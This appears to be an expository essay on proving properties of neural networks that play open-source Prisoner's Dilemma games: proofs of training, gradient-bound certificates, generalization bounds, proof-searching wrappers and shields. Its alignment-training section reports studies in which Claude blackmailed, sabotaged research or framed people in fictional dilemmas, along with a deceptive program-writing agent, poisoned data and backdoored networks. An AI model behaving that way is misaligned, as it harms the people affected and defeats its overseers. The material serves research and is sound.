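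Repeating a random sample of updates catches frequent cheating more reliably than rare cheating. Suppose the trainer commits to the weights after every update and the checker repeats 1% of the updates. If the trainer broke the rules in 500 updates, the chance that the sample misses all of them is below 1%. If the trainer broke the rules in only one, the chance of missing it is 99%, and one false update is enough to replace the entire network. The checker should therefore also check how much each update changes the weights, since a replacement would probably be much larger than an ordinary change.

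Checkpoints are also weaker evidence when the trainer uses floating-point numbers, because a repeated segment may differ slightly from the original unless the checker reproduces the trainer's rounding exactly. If the checker accepts small differences, a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. Xia and colleagues mention work that removes the differences between machines. Akgül and colleagues add that trainers can manipulate logs or select which checkpoints to show, and they recommend publishing the commitments before training starts.

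### Where weights come from and what they do

Even a perfect proof of training does not show that a network cooperates. FairBot needs a proof that the network returns C when given FairBot's code as input, and the statement M = Train(D) does not refer to this input or any other. Once FairBot has the weights, the same weights give the same answer whether they came from an honest training run or someone typed them in. Knowing where they came from could help with the proof only if there were also a theorem about what the training procedure produces.

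A correct training run on badly chosen data also passes verification. If the data set contains thousands of games in which the target answer is to defect against a certain kind of program, every update is valid and the network will probably learn to defect against such programs. A zero-knowledge proof can make this harder to notice, because the other player never sees the data.

Akgül and colleagues' system can also prove that no more than a fixed share of the examples came from a given category, such as medical texts. But the circuit counts only the labels attached to the examples, so it doesn't detect mislabelled data. Proofs of fine-tuning also don't show how the base model was trained, although it contains nearly all the weights.

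Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem either, because people can give a model behaviour that inspecting it does not reveal.

### Training by an agreed recipe

A proof of how a network was trained still rules out networks that somebody constructed by hand, such as those in which Szász and colleagues hid behaviour that appears only under certain rounding. It can also prevent the opponent from choosing the network.

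The players first agree on a training recipe, which specifies the data, architecture, algorithm and settings. Both can examine the data before they accept it. They then choose the seed for each network together. Each player commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum is the seed. This prevents a player from training with many seeds and submitting whichever network suits them best. A proof of training, or a repeated run, confirms that each player followed the recipe.

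The opponent's network is now a random draw from the networks that the recipe can produce, so evidence about other draws is relevant to it. The players could train 300 more networks with different seeds and examine them as thoroughly as they like. If all 300 pass, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the recipe's networks would fail the same examination. Without an agreed recipe, testing those 300 networks would provide no evidence about one that the opponent had picked.

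This is practical only for small networks. For large ones, the players would have to study a few examples and hope that the rest work the same way, which was not true of many of the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

The evidence is also statistical, so FairBot can't act on it. A different program could act on it by cooperating with every network that provably came from the recipe and defecting against all others. It would resemble CliqueBot, except that it would accept a family of networks instead of a single program. Any network in that family that defects could exploit it, and it would defect against cooperators trained in any other way.

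## Theorems about what a training procedure will produce

FairBot can't act on statistics about a training recipe, but it could act on a theorem about one. Let T be a training procedure, S a specification and W the weights that the counterpart disclosed. The argument would be:

1. Every run of T produces a network that meets S.
2. W came from a run of T.
3. So the network with weights W meets S.

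If PA proves both premises, it also proves the conclusion. The first premise makes this approach attractive. T is a short program plus a data set, so a theorem about it need not mention the 70 billion numbers that one run produced. One proof would cover every network T can produce.

Proving the second premise can take a lot of computation. Cryptographic proofs of training are strong evidence for it, but a proof in PA would be an execution trace of the whole run. Training Llama-2-70B on about 2 trillion tokens took some 8 × 10^23 operations, six billion times as many as answering the 1,000-token prompt considered earlier. A proof of what the network does on one input is far shorter if it traces only the computation of that answer. The substitution could only save work for statements about very many inputs, such as the fairness condition.

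It also matters what "every run" includes. If T fixes the data, the settings and the seed, it can produce only one result, and the first premise amounts to a statement about W. If T allows any data, the premise is false for any S worth proving, because somebody could train on examples of defection. A useful theorem has to cover a range of runs between these extremes, such as all seeds or all data sets close to an agreed one.

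The premise that training produces a correct network from every seed can fail even on very simple tasks. Gross and colleagues trained networks from different seeds to find the largest of four numbers, and some of the networks made mistakes.

### Bounding every network that altered data could produce

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, prove statements of this kind for data sets close to a given one. In their notation, M(D) stands for the weights that the procedure M produces from the data set D. They want to show that

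for every permitted data set D′, the weights M(D′) have property P.

The permitted data sets are those made from D by slightly changing up to n examples, removing up to n, or replacing up to n with any others. Training on each of them is infeasible, because there are about 10^41 ways to remove ten examples from a set of 60,000.

Their method instead keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight and carries these limits through the training run. Each update has four steps:

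1. From the limits on the weights, calculate limits on the network's outputs for each example.
2. From these, calculate limits on each example's gradient.
3. Combine the examples in the batch, allowing for the worst that n altered ones could do.
4. For the new lower limit, subtract the largest possible gradient (times the learning rate) from the old lower limit. For the new upper limit, subtract the smallest possible gradient from the old upper limit.

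The final limits enclose every network that any permitted data set could have produced. If all the networks within those limits have property P, the statement is proved.

The one-weight network from the previous section shows how this works. Its weight starts at w = 1, its learning rate is 1/16, and its only training example is x = 2 with the answer 6. Suppose an adversary can change the answer to any number y from 5 to 7. The gradient is 4(2w − y), which lies between −20 and −12 at w = 1, so the new weight lies between 1.75 and 2.25. These limits are exact. In the second update, the output lies between 3.5 and 4.5 and the gradient between −14 and −2, which gives limits of 1.875 and 3.125 for the new weight, a wider range than it can actually reach.

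| Updates | Weights that some y really produces | Limits from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.75 to 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.13 to 2.88 | 1.88 to 3.13 |
| 10 | 2.50 to 3.50 | −25.3 to 31.3 |

The true range never gets wider than 1, because training pulls the weight towards y/2. But each update changes the distance d between the calculated limits to 1.5d + 0.5, and after 20 updates it is over 3,300. This happens because step 4 subtracts from the upper limit a gradient that only a small weight could have, whereas a large weight has a large gradient, which pulls it back. Intervals omit dependencies in the same way when a verifier analyses a controller over many steps.

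The third step needs an extra rule when the adversary can insert arbitrary examples, since a single extreme one could move the weights by any amount. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change the training procedure so that it cuts off every entry of an example's gradient at ±κ. In a batch of b examples, the average gradient for one weight is then at most

(1/b) × (sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ).

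This again overestimates the danger, because it assumes the worst n examples for each weight separately, while a real adversary has to choose the same n examples for all the weights.

All these guarantees assume that the starting point, the order of the examples and the settings are fixed, so each guarantee covers only one seed. That would suit players who choose the seed together. Sosnin and colleagues say they could relax the assumptions, but that this would take more computation and give looser limits.

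### How fast the bounds loosen

In their smallest experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with 10 weights on 128 points in the plane, using 14 updates. The adversary could flip the label of one point. They compared several ways of calculating the limits:

| Method | Distance between limits, summed over the 10 weights | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear relaxation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 s |
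| Exact for each update, with intervals in between | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact for the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The third row shows that most of the looseness comes from discarding, between updates, how the weights depend on each other and on which label the adversary flipped. Treating each update exactly without tracking these dependencies lowers the total only from 340 to 199. The exact method does track them, but it has to solve one optimization problem that contains a copy of all the weights for every update, which is infeasible for a large network. It isn't necessary in this experiment, because there are only 128 possible flips and a classifier can be trained for each one, as Sosnin and colleagues did to confirm that the limits are exact.

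For larger networks they used only intervals, which typically adds less than twice the time of ordinary training. In a network that predicts household electricity use, the guarantees got weaker with more units, more layers or a higher learning rate, and stronger with larger batches. Useful guarantees often required training for fewer passes through the data.

For two image tasks, they froze a network's earlier layers and applied the method only to fine-tuning the last part. One network separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Its fine-tuning batches contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease that was new to it. Its guaranteed accuracy stayed above its accuracy before fine-tuning when fewer than about 600 scans per batch were mislabelled.

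It can be easier to choose a training procedure that is simple to prove things about. An older method by Levine and Feizi splits the data into thousands of parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote, so changing one label affects only one model. If 2,000 out of 3,000 models vote for C, an adversary who flips up to 499 labels can't change the result. The proof is one line of arithmetic and doesn't depend on what happens inside the models. On handwritten digits, this method gave stronger guarantees than abstract gradient training in every comparison, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds and produced 3,000 networks instead of one.

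For a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both methods prove that an answer is stable, but somebody still has to run the original network to learn its answer. If the original network cooperates with FairBot and the certificate holds, then every network trained on a nearby data set also cooperates with FairBot. This would be valuable if outsiders had supplied part of the data and might have slipped in a few hundred bad examples, but it is little use against an opponent who assembled the data and could have changed all of it.

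Differential privacy comes closer to a theorem about every run. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one example and any set Z of possible results,

P(M(A) is in Z) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) is in Z) + δ.

DP-SGD, a standard method from 2016, achieves differential privacy by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The guarantee holds for every data set and doesn't depend on the number of weights. Let Z be the set of networks that defect against FairBot, and let ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If training on B produces a network in Z with a probability of 0.1%, then adding one malicious example raises that probability to at most 0.27%. With seven malicious examples, the factor becomes e^7, or about 1,100, and the upper bound exceeds 100%. The 0.1% has to be established by another method, because differential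 privacy only compares one training run with another.

### Bounds on the average error

Generalization bounds start from the assumption that the training examples are random draws from some distribution. They limit how often a network is wrong on new draws from the same distribution. Write R(W) for this true error rate and R̂(W) for the error rate on the m training examples. One of the simplest bounds is

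R(W) ≤ R̂(W) + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

K is the length of W in bits, in a code fixed before the data is seen. The bound holds for all networks at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit many examples by luck. PAC-Bayes bounds use a similar formula for a distribution over networks, but replace K with a measure of how far training has moved this distribution from one fixed in advance.

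For large networks, these bounds are often vacuous, meaning that the upper limit they place on the error is 100% or higher. At 8 bits per weight, the model with 70 billion weights has K = 5.6 × 10^11. If its 2 trillion training tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens, there were 2 billion documents, and the square root is about 9.8, which would allow an error of 980%. If each token is counted as an example instead, the square root falls to 0.31.

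Tokens within a document are not independent, so the simple formula can't treat each one as a data point. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, handled this dependence with martingales, a tool from probability theory for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. By also compressing the weights, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to Llama-2-70B. They describe these as the first such bounds for language models that companies deploy and that write good text.

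That is real progress, but the guarantees are still modest. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proved upper bound of 40.9% for an image classifier's error on ImageNet photographs. It also warns that bounds for a compressed or quantized model may not hold for the original. This matters less if the player submits the compressed version. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that such bounds may not capture things like a model's biases.

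The bounds get much tighter if the players agree on a base model and each chooses only a prompt for it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies this approach. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 1,500 bits. By the simple formula, roughly 210,000 examples are enough to limit the gap between training error and true error to 5 percentage points, compared with about 80 trillion for all the weights.

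Because these bounds hold for all networks at once, nobody has to prove how W was trained. A checker needs the error on the examples, the length of W, and some reason to believe the examples are random draws. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues in which one party proves to another that a learned model is probably approximately correct in this sense. But players who can draw fresh examples after committing to their weights will usually do better with an ordinary test, such as the audit with random programs described above.

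A generalization bound also can't serve as the first premise for FairBot. PA can prove the general theorem, but the theorem allows the bound to fail for some unlikely data sets, and PA can't prove that this data set isn't one of them.

### A rival who chooses the input

Suppose a network plays against programs from a list of 10,000, all equally likely. The network answers correctly if it cooperates with a program that cooperates with it and defects against one that defects. If we could ignore the unlucky draws and had a proof that the network's average error is at most 5%, it would be wrong about at most 500 programs.

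The proof does not show whether the network is right about FairBot or any other single program on the list. It is equally valid for a network that is wrong about FairBot and 499 other programs and for one that is right about FairBot and wrong about 500 others.

Against random opponents, these errors would lose the network at most 0.05 points per game on average, since each one means, at worst, cooperating with a defector and getting 0 points instead of 1. But in this game a rival reads the weights and can try out programs before submitting one. If 5% of the programs are defectors that the network cooperates with, the rival finds one after 20 random tries on average, and has only a 0.6% chance of finding none in 100. The rival then submits that program and gets 4 points while the network's owner gets 0, so the network is wrong every time against this rival even though the proof was correct.

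A small enough average error rules out all exceptions. A proved error below 1 in 10,000 would mean that the network makes no errors on this list. For the language model's 10^18,453 possible prompts, the same argument requires an error below 10^−18,453, which no sample could establish. The accuracy proofs by Gross and colleagues have an advantage here, because a player can check whether they cover a particular input, whereas a generalization bound only limits the total error.

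### Certifying a substitute for generalization

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) consider existing generalization bounds too loose for certifying real networks, so they instead certify a measurement that tends to accompany good generalization.

The measurement builds on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights are nudged. A nudge of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the loss near the trained weight is w², but by 1 if it is 100w². Networks in flatter regions tend to do better on new data. Since a single nudge can miss a sharp region close by, Tan and colleagues apply a series of nudges, each calculated from a fresh random batch of training data. They record the sharpness s each time, then measure how much s² divided by the loss fluctuates over the series by taking the standard deviation of its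 logarithm. Low fluctuation counts as evidence of good generalization.

The certificate is a zero-knowledge proof that this value is below a public threshold for the committed weights and data. Producing it takes 89 minutes for VGG-11. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving all 150 training passes would take 118,671 hours, about 80,000 times as long.

Tan and colleagues prove that near a minimum that is stable under these nudges, the expected squared sharpness stays below a fixed multiple of the initial loss, and that exponential growth implies an unstable minimum. Neither result shows that a low measurement implies a small error on new data. They state that such a certificate verifies the value of the measurement, not its link to generalization.

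They report that the measurement flagged networks with planted backdoors even when test accuracy and ordinary sharpness did not, so it may be useful for screening. But they explain that a network can have a backdoor that responds only to triggers outside the data distribution and still generalize well by the usual definition. A network that defects only when it is given FairBot's code could easily be of this kind.

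### Training a network so that a proof exists

Certified training, by contrast, aims to produce a network that a verifier can handle, and the proof comes after training. A 2018 method by Gowal and colleagues, which Sosnin and colleagues build on, uses interval bounds during training. For each example, it calculates the worst scores that the bounds allow for any input in a small box around the example. It then adjusts the weights to improve those worst scores, whereas ordinary training improves the actual scores.

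Certified training pushes a network towards weights that give tighter interval bounds. Suppose a network's winning score is ahead by 10·max(0, x) − 9·max(0, x), for x between 0.9 and 1.1. This simplifies to x, so the lead is at least 0.9. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately and give a lower bound of 10 × 0.9 − 9 × 1.1 = −0.9, which is too low to prove that the lead is positive. If training replaces 10 and 9 with 1 and 0, the network computes the same function, but the interval bound rises to 0.9.

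In real networks, this reduces accuracy because it also penalizes large opposing terms that were useful. The best easily verifiable network that Ladner and colleagues report on classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while good ordinary networks exceed 95%. Its local robustness can be proved for about two thirds of the photographs.

Engineers do something similar with networks that control machines. They train the controller together with a second network V, which assigns a number to every state. If V is positive everywhere except at the target state, and a verifier proves that V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system approaches the target. For the controller that halves its state x, V = x² works, since (x/2)² is a quarter of x². That one-line calculation proves the controller approaches its target, whereas interval bounds for the same controller grew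 at every step.

Engineers usually train both networks on sample states first. A verifier then searches all states within some limits for one where V fails to decrease. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and continue training. As a result, the proof often holds for a smaller set of states, or the controller acts more cautiously. The safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark have much the same form, and the verifier found counterexamples in half of those problems.

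Self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024, apply the idea to single answers. The model learns to give an answer and then prove to a checker that the answer is correct. Suppose the task is to find the largest number that divides both 30 and 42. The model answers 6 and also supplies the numbers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would pass this check.

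*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the checker's guarantee against accepting false answers holds for every possible prover, however it was trained, while the model's success in convincing the checker is only guaranteed on average over some distribution of inputs. A rival can therefore look for inputs on which the model fails to produce a valid proof, but can't use them to get a false answer accepted. In this respect, a self-proving model that succeeds 95% of the time is much safer than a model with a proved average error of 5%. However, the self-proving model loses some usable accuracy, because a correct answer without a convincing proof counts as a failure.

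The method needs a task whose correct answers are defined precisely enough to check, and somebody has to write the checker by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* investigates trained checkers, which could extend the method to less precisely defined tasks. Anyone relying on a trained checker would also need a proof about the checker's network.

In all three cases, the proof is about the finished weights or a single output. A bad network fails the check, so it doesn't matter whether the trainer was honest, used the declared data or stopped halfway. The first two premises of the substitution argument are therefore unnecessary. For cooperation by proof, training a network so that somebody can prove it fair looks more promising than proving that training makes networks fair. Nobody has yet done either for the fairness condition.

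### How alignment training carries over to new situations

Besides the formal properties discussed so far, players would like theorems about conduct, for example that every model trained on examples of fair dealing deals fairly. But the evidence suggests that small differences in the training data can change a model's conduct a lot, in ways that nobody can yet calculate.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it in several ways:

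| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| the same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | about the same as the row above |

All of these data sets consist of good behaviour. A theorem that good examples produce good conduct would have to explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues found the first result surprising. For the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate rose to 19%.

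The broader audits matter more for the first premise. Training on the advice data reduced misbehaviour in audits of other situations, whereas training on near copies of the test only lowered the rate measured in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such near copies and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues write that Opus 4.5's score of 0% doesn't guarantee good behaviour in all situations, and that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

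Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, in Anthropic's general experience as of December 2026, alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He cites anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment as one reason for his team's new priorities.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So alignment training can carry over to new settings, and people may get better at predicting when it does. But these methods only made models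 misbehave less often in tests, while the first premise requires a statement about every run and every input covered by S. For most kinds of conduct, nobody has a formal S.

### Where the substitution works

For simple enough models, the substitution argument does work. In the example with one weight, each update turns w into w/2 + y/4, so after t updates from a starting weight w₀,

w = y/2 + (w₀ − y/2)/2^t.

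For every starting weight from 0 to 10 and every answer y from 5 to 7, the weight after ten updates therefore lies between 2.49 and 3.51. Every run in this range then satisfies S, the property that the network gives a positive output for every positive input. We can prove this without using the final weight from any particular run.

The loss of many linear models has a single lowest point, and with suitable settings training provably approaches it from any starting point. The loss of an ordinary neural network has no single lowest point, and training with different random seeds produces different networks.

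Such a theorem may still be possible for a small neural network if S is narrow and the players have agreed on the recipe. They could fix the data and settings, choose the seed together, and let S be the statement that the network cooperates with FairBot. They would then run the recipe once and check that it does. If abstract gradient training shows that changing up to n examples cannot alter this result, they have a theorem about a whole family of training runs, which holds even if somebody tampered with that many examples without either player noticing.

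But a verifier can also examine a small network directly. Suppose a network the size of those in ACAS Xu trains once on each of a million examples. That takes about 8 × 10^10 operations, so a PA proof of the second premise would fill about 8 terabytes at 100 symbols per operation. By the earlier estimate, a shortened certificate about the finished weights takes up roughly 250 MB, and it can cover a continuous range of inputs. The certificate is about 30,000 times shorter than the PA proof and doesn't require a theorem about training.

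Proving a theorem about the training procedure, instead of checking the trained network directly, makes more sense if the weights have to stay secret or if somebody retrains the network so often that checking every version is a burden. In the game with readable programs, the weights are public, and checking a small network often takes only seconds.

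## A proved program around an unproved network

Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit programs, and a network can be one part of a program. Ordinary code can look for a proof that the counterpart cooperates, return C if it finds one, and otherwise let the network decide. The fairness condition is then easy to prove even for a network that nobody understands, because the condition covers only cases that the network doesn't decide.

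### The program and its proof

The program below follows the proof-searching agents of Critch and colleagues, except that when the search fails, it calls a network instead of automatically defecting.

```
def wrapper(opponent):
    if proof_exists("opponent cooperates with wrapper", budget):
        return C
    return network(opponent)
```

The budget is k + G(ℓ), as in Critch's theorem. The proof of fairness has four steps:

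1. Suppose a proof within the budget shows that X cooperates with the wrapper.
2. The search covers every string up to that length, so it finds a valid proof.
3. The test succeeds, and the program returns C.
4. The last line never runs, so the network's answer makes no difference.

The proof would still hold if a coin flip replaced the network, so the owner can retrain the network every day without a new proof.

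The players can keep the weights out of the statement they prove. Suppose each submits its code and its weights in separate files, and each program looks for a proof that the counterpart's code cooperates with its own *whatever the two weight files contain*. Let A be the sentence "wrapper 1 cooperates with wrapper 2 for all weights", and B the same sentence with the wrappers swapped. If B has a proof within the budget, wrapper 1 finds it and cooperates for all weights, so A is true. The same holds with A and B swapped, which gives the first line of the Löbian circle. Both sentences describe a few lines of code, so the length of the proofs no longer depends on the 70 billion weights. A program that reads a counterpart's code can also skip the weight file, which would not fit into a language model's context window.

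The full search is still far too slow, as it is for FairBot. A usable version would check any certificate it receives, search for a proof until a time limit, and then use the network. The program's fairness condition would be narrowed to match this limited search.

### Cooperation without a proof

CooperateBot is fair too, so fairness alone doesn't protect the wrapper's owner. Soundness protects the owner when the search succeeds, as it does for FairBot, but when the search fails, the owner's protection depends on the network. If the network cooperates with even one program that defects, a rival can find that program, submit it and score 4 points. Two wrappers then cooperate with each other but do not form a program equilibrium, because an owner can score more by switching to the defecting program.

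The safest last line is "return D", which turns the wrapper into FairBot and removes the network's influence on the game. Keeping the network is riskier, but it may earn more points when no rival chooses the opponents. Suppose the wrapper meets 100 programs for which it finds no proof, of which 60 do whatever the wrapper does and 40 always defect. Cooperating with all 100 earns 180 points, while defecting against them all earns 100. If a rival reads the weights before choosing the opponents, however, the owner should expect to meet one of the 40 that always defect every time.

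The last line also affects which programs will cooperate with the wrapper. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the wrapper, that proof must show that its search against DefectBot fails and that the network then outputs D. Proving the second part requires an execution trace of the network, about 14 petabytes long for the language model considered earlier, but is trivial if the last line is "return D" instead.

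### No other way to act

The proof concerns the value the program returns, so it protects the counterpart only if this value alone determines what happens. Suppose cooperating means sending a payment. If the network also has the password to the account, it can take the money back after the program returns C, and the proof remains correct.

Only the wrapper should hold the key that authorizes the action. It should run the network separately, because a network that could write to the wrapper's memory could change the decision. It should accept nothing from the network except C or D, and return D if no answer arrives in time, so that a network that never answers can't prevent a decision. A bug in the proof checker would be just as harmful, but checkers can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a 300-line Python checker for proofs in standard set theory.

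The counterpart must also know that the disclosed program is the one in control. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal specification before it lets a device act. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys. A wrapper on such hardware could be the only program able to sign a payment. But the proposal depended on hardware that nobody had yet proved secure, and they list a formal model of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

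### A shield for a learned driver

Engineers use a similar design for machines. A simple controller, proved safe, overrides a learned controller's commands whenever they would be dangerous. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call this override a shield.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds a network chooses an acceleration of at most 2 m/s², and the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s². At speed v the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. The shield calculates where the network's choice would leave the car after 0.1 seconds. It allows the choice if the car would still have room to stop, and otherwise it brakes fully.

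| | Distance left | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.00 m | 30.0 m/s | 75.00 m |
| Network accelerates, shield allows it | 76.99 m | 30.2 m/s | 76.00 m |
| Network would accelerate again | 73.96 m | 30.4 m/s | 77.01 m |
| Shield brakes instead | 74.00 m | 29.6 m/s | 73.01 m |

The proof is by induction. If the shield allows the network's choice, its test ensures that the car can still stop. If the shield brakes instead, the distance left and the stopping distance both shrink by 0.1v − 0.03 metres, so the car can still stop if it could before. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the network's weights or outputs.

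It does use a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², though, which assumes a dry road. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car in the last row hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, or 60 km/h, even though the original arithmetic is correct.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends monitoring a running system for signs that the assumptions have failed. The paper adds that switching the system off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it into a safe state. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller. In this example, it could be a shield that always assumes a wet road and keeps 112.5 metres free at 30 m/s.

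A safe action is easier to identify in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in driving, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point whatever the other player does, while a car's shield needs a model of the road. But a shield's usefulness depends on how good its safe action is. Two players who always fall back on defection lose everything they could have gained from cooperating, which is a more serious loss than the delay caused by a car that brakes too often.

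### Language models that read and write the programs

A program could ask a language model to read its counterpart's code instead of proving what the counterpart will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this approach on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library. The researchers asked language models whether each program would cooperate in all of ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs. It still scored 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just reacting to suggestive names.

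Current models would probably do better, but the people who wrote these programs were not trying to fool a reader, as a defector would. A 12% error rate means about 29 misjudged programs out of 239, and a rival needs only one program that the reader wrongly trusts.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches, and before each new match an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

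The deceptive agents did not score substantially better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiply, the agents that simply maximized their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative and a deceptive population were stable. The programs relied less on reading code as the matches went on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and mostly reacted to the opponent's past moves, which is impossible in a game played only once.

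One deceptive agent planned to hide its simulation of the opponent's next move behind misleading comments and a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move". The finished code contains neither, and the simulation is in plain view. The code also counts taking the opponent's coin as a lead of 2 points, although the rules make it 3. So neither the agent's stated plan nor its apparent intention was a reliable guide to what the program does.

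In another experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. In ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. Only one of the 58 defections came right after a round in which both programs had cooperated, so most came from pairs that had not yet started to cooperate or had stopped. The instructions included simple ways to judge the opponent's code, such as counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", or perhaps cooperating if the code has fewer than five lines. A program that used the line-count rule would cooperate with DefectBot, which has two lines.

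In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini improve programs step by step. The model read the opponent's code, wrote a response, and received the resulting score and any error messages. In three games where both players always get the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In one of these games, the two final programs choose the first action every time, and each contains a comment with a request that the other keep cooperating. Players have no incentive to defect in these games, so the result doesn't show that such programs would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Lin and colleagues discuss only in theory.

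The method was much less reliable in a task where two players must meet at food items on a 5-by-5 grid and pick them up together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end. At some steps the code didn't run.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) goes further and replaces code with plain English. Each strategy is a short text, and one player decides whether to share a sum equally with the other or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and works out what the deciding player's strategy implies. Nine strategies produced 81 decisions, and 55 of them were to share. Strategies that share only under certain conditions did best. But one of these, written to punish players who are too generous to exploiters, took all the money from four strategies that shared with it, including two that shared with every strategy except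 the purely selfish one.

Glass argues that judgement handles different wordings of the same strategy better than proof does, though it leads to occasional misreadings. He considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary programs written by an adversary. He reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, attempts to analyse opponents failed so badly that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random. The wrapper, however, cooperates with counterparts that make a proof easy, so it doesn't need to analyse arbitrary programs. Programmers have a reason to write such counterparts.

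None of these experiments proved anything about the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they used no formal verification, and leave open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checkable safety proofs. Lin and colleagues ran the code and measured its score, and Glass relied on a language model's reading. Lean did check the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues report, but people designed those programs. A wrapper could combine the two approaches by letting a language model write the certificate and ordinary code check it. If the model misunderstood a program, the check would usually reject the certificate, and the wrapper would miss a chance to cooperate. Without the check, the same mistake could lead it to cooperate with a defector.

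### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to use proofs in this way to make AI safe in general. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

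In the car example, the formulas for speed and distance are the world model, "never hit the obstacle" is the specification, and the induction is the proof. The local robustness proofs described earlier had no world model, because they concerned only a network's output.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of guarantee, especially when someone is looking for weaknesses. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory has since reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

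They accept degrees of rigour. Their scale for world models runs from no model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics. On their scale for specifications, a plain-English text that an AI system interprets, like the strategies in Glass's game, is at level 2 of 7. They also see a use for certificates between parties that don't trust each other, and point out that several nuclear treaties were possible partly because each side could check the other's compliance. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

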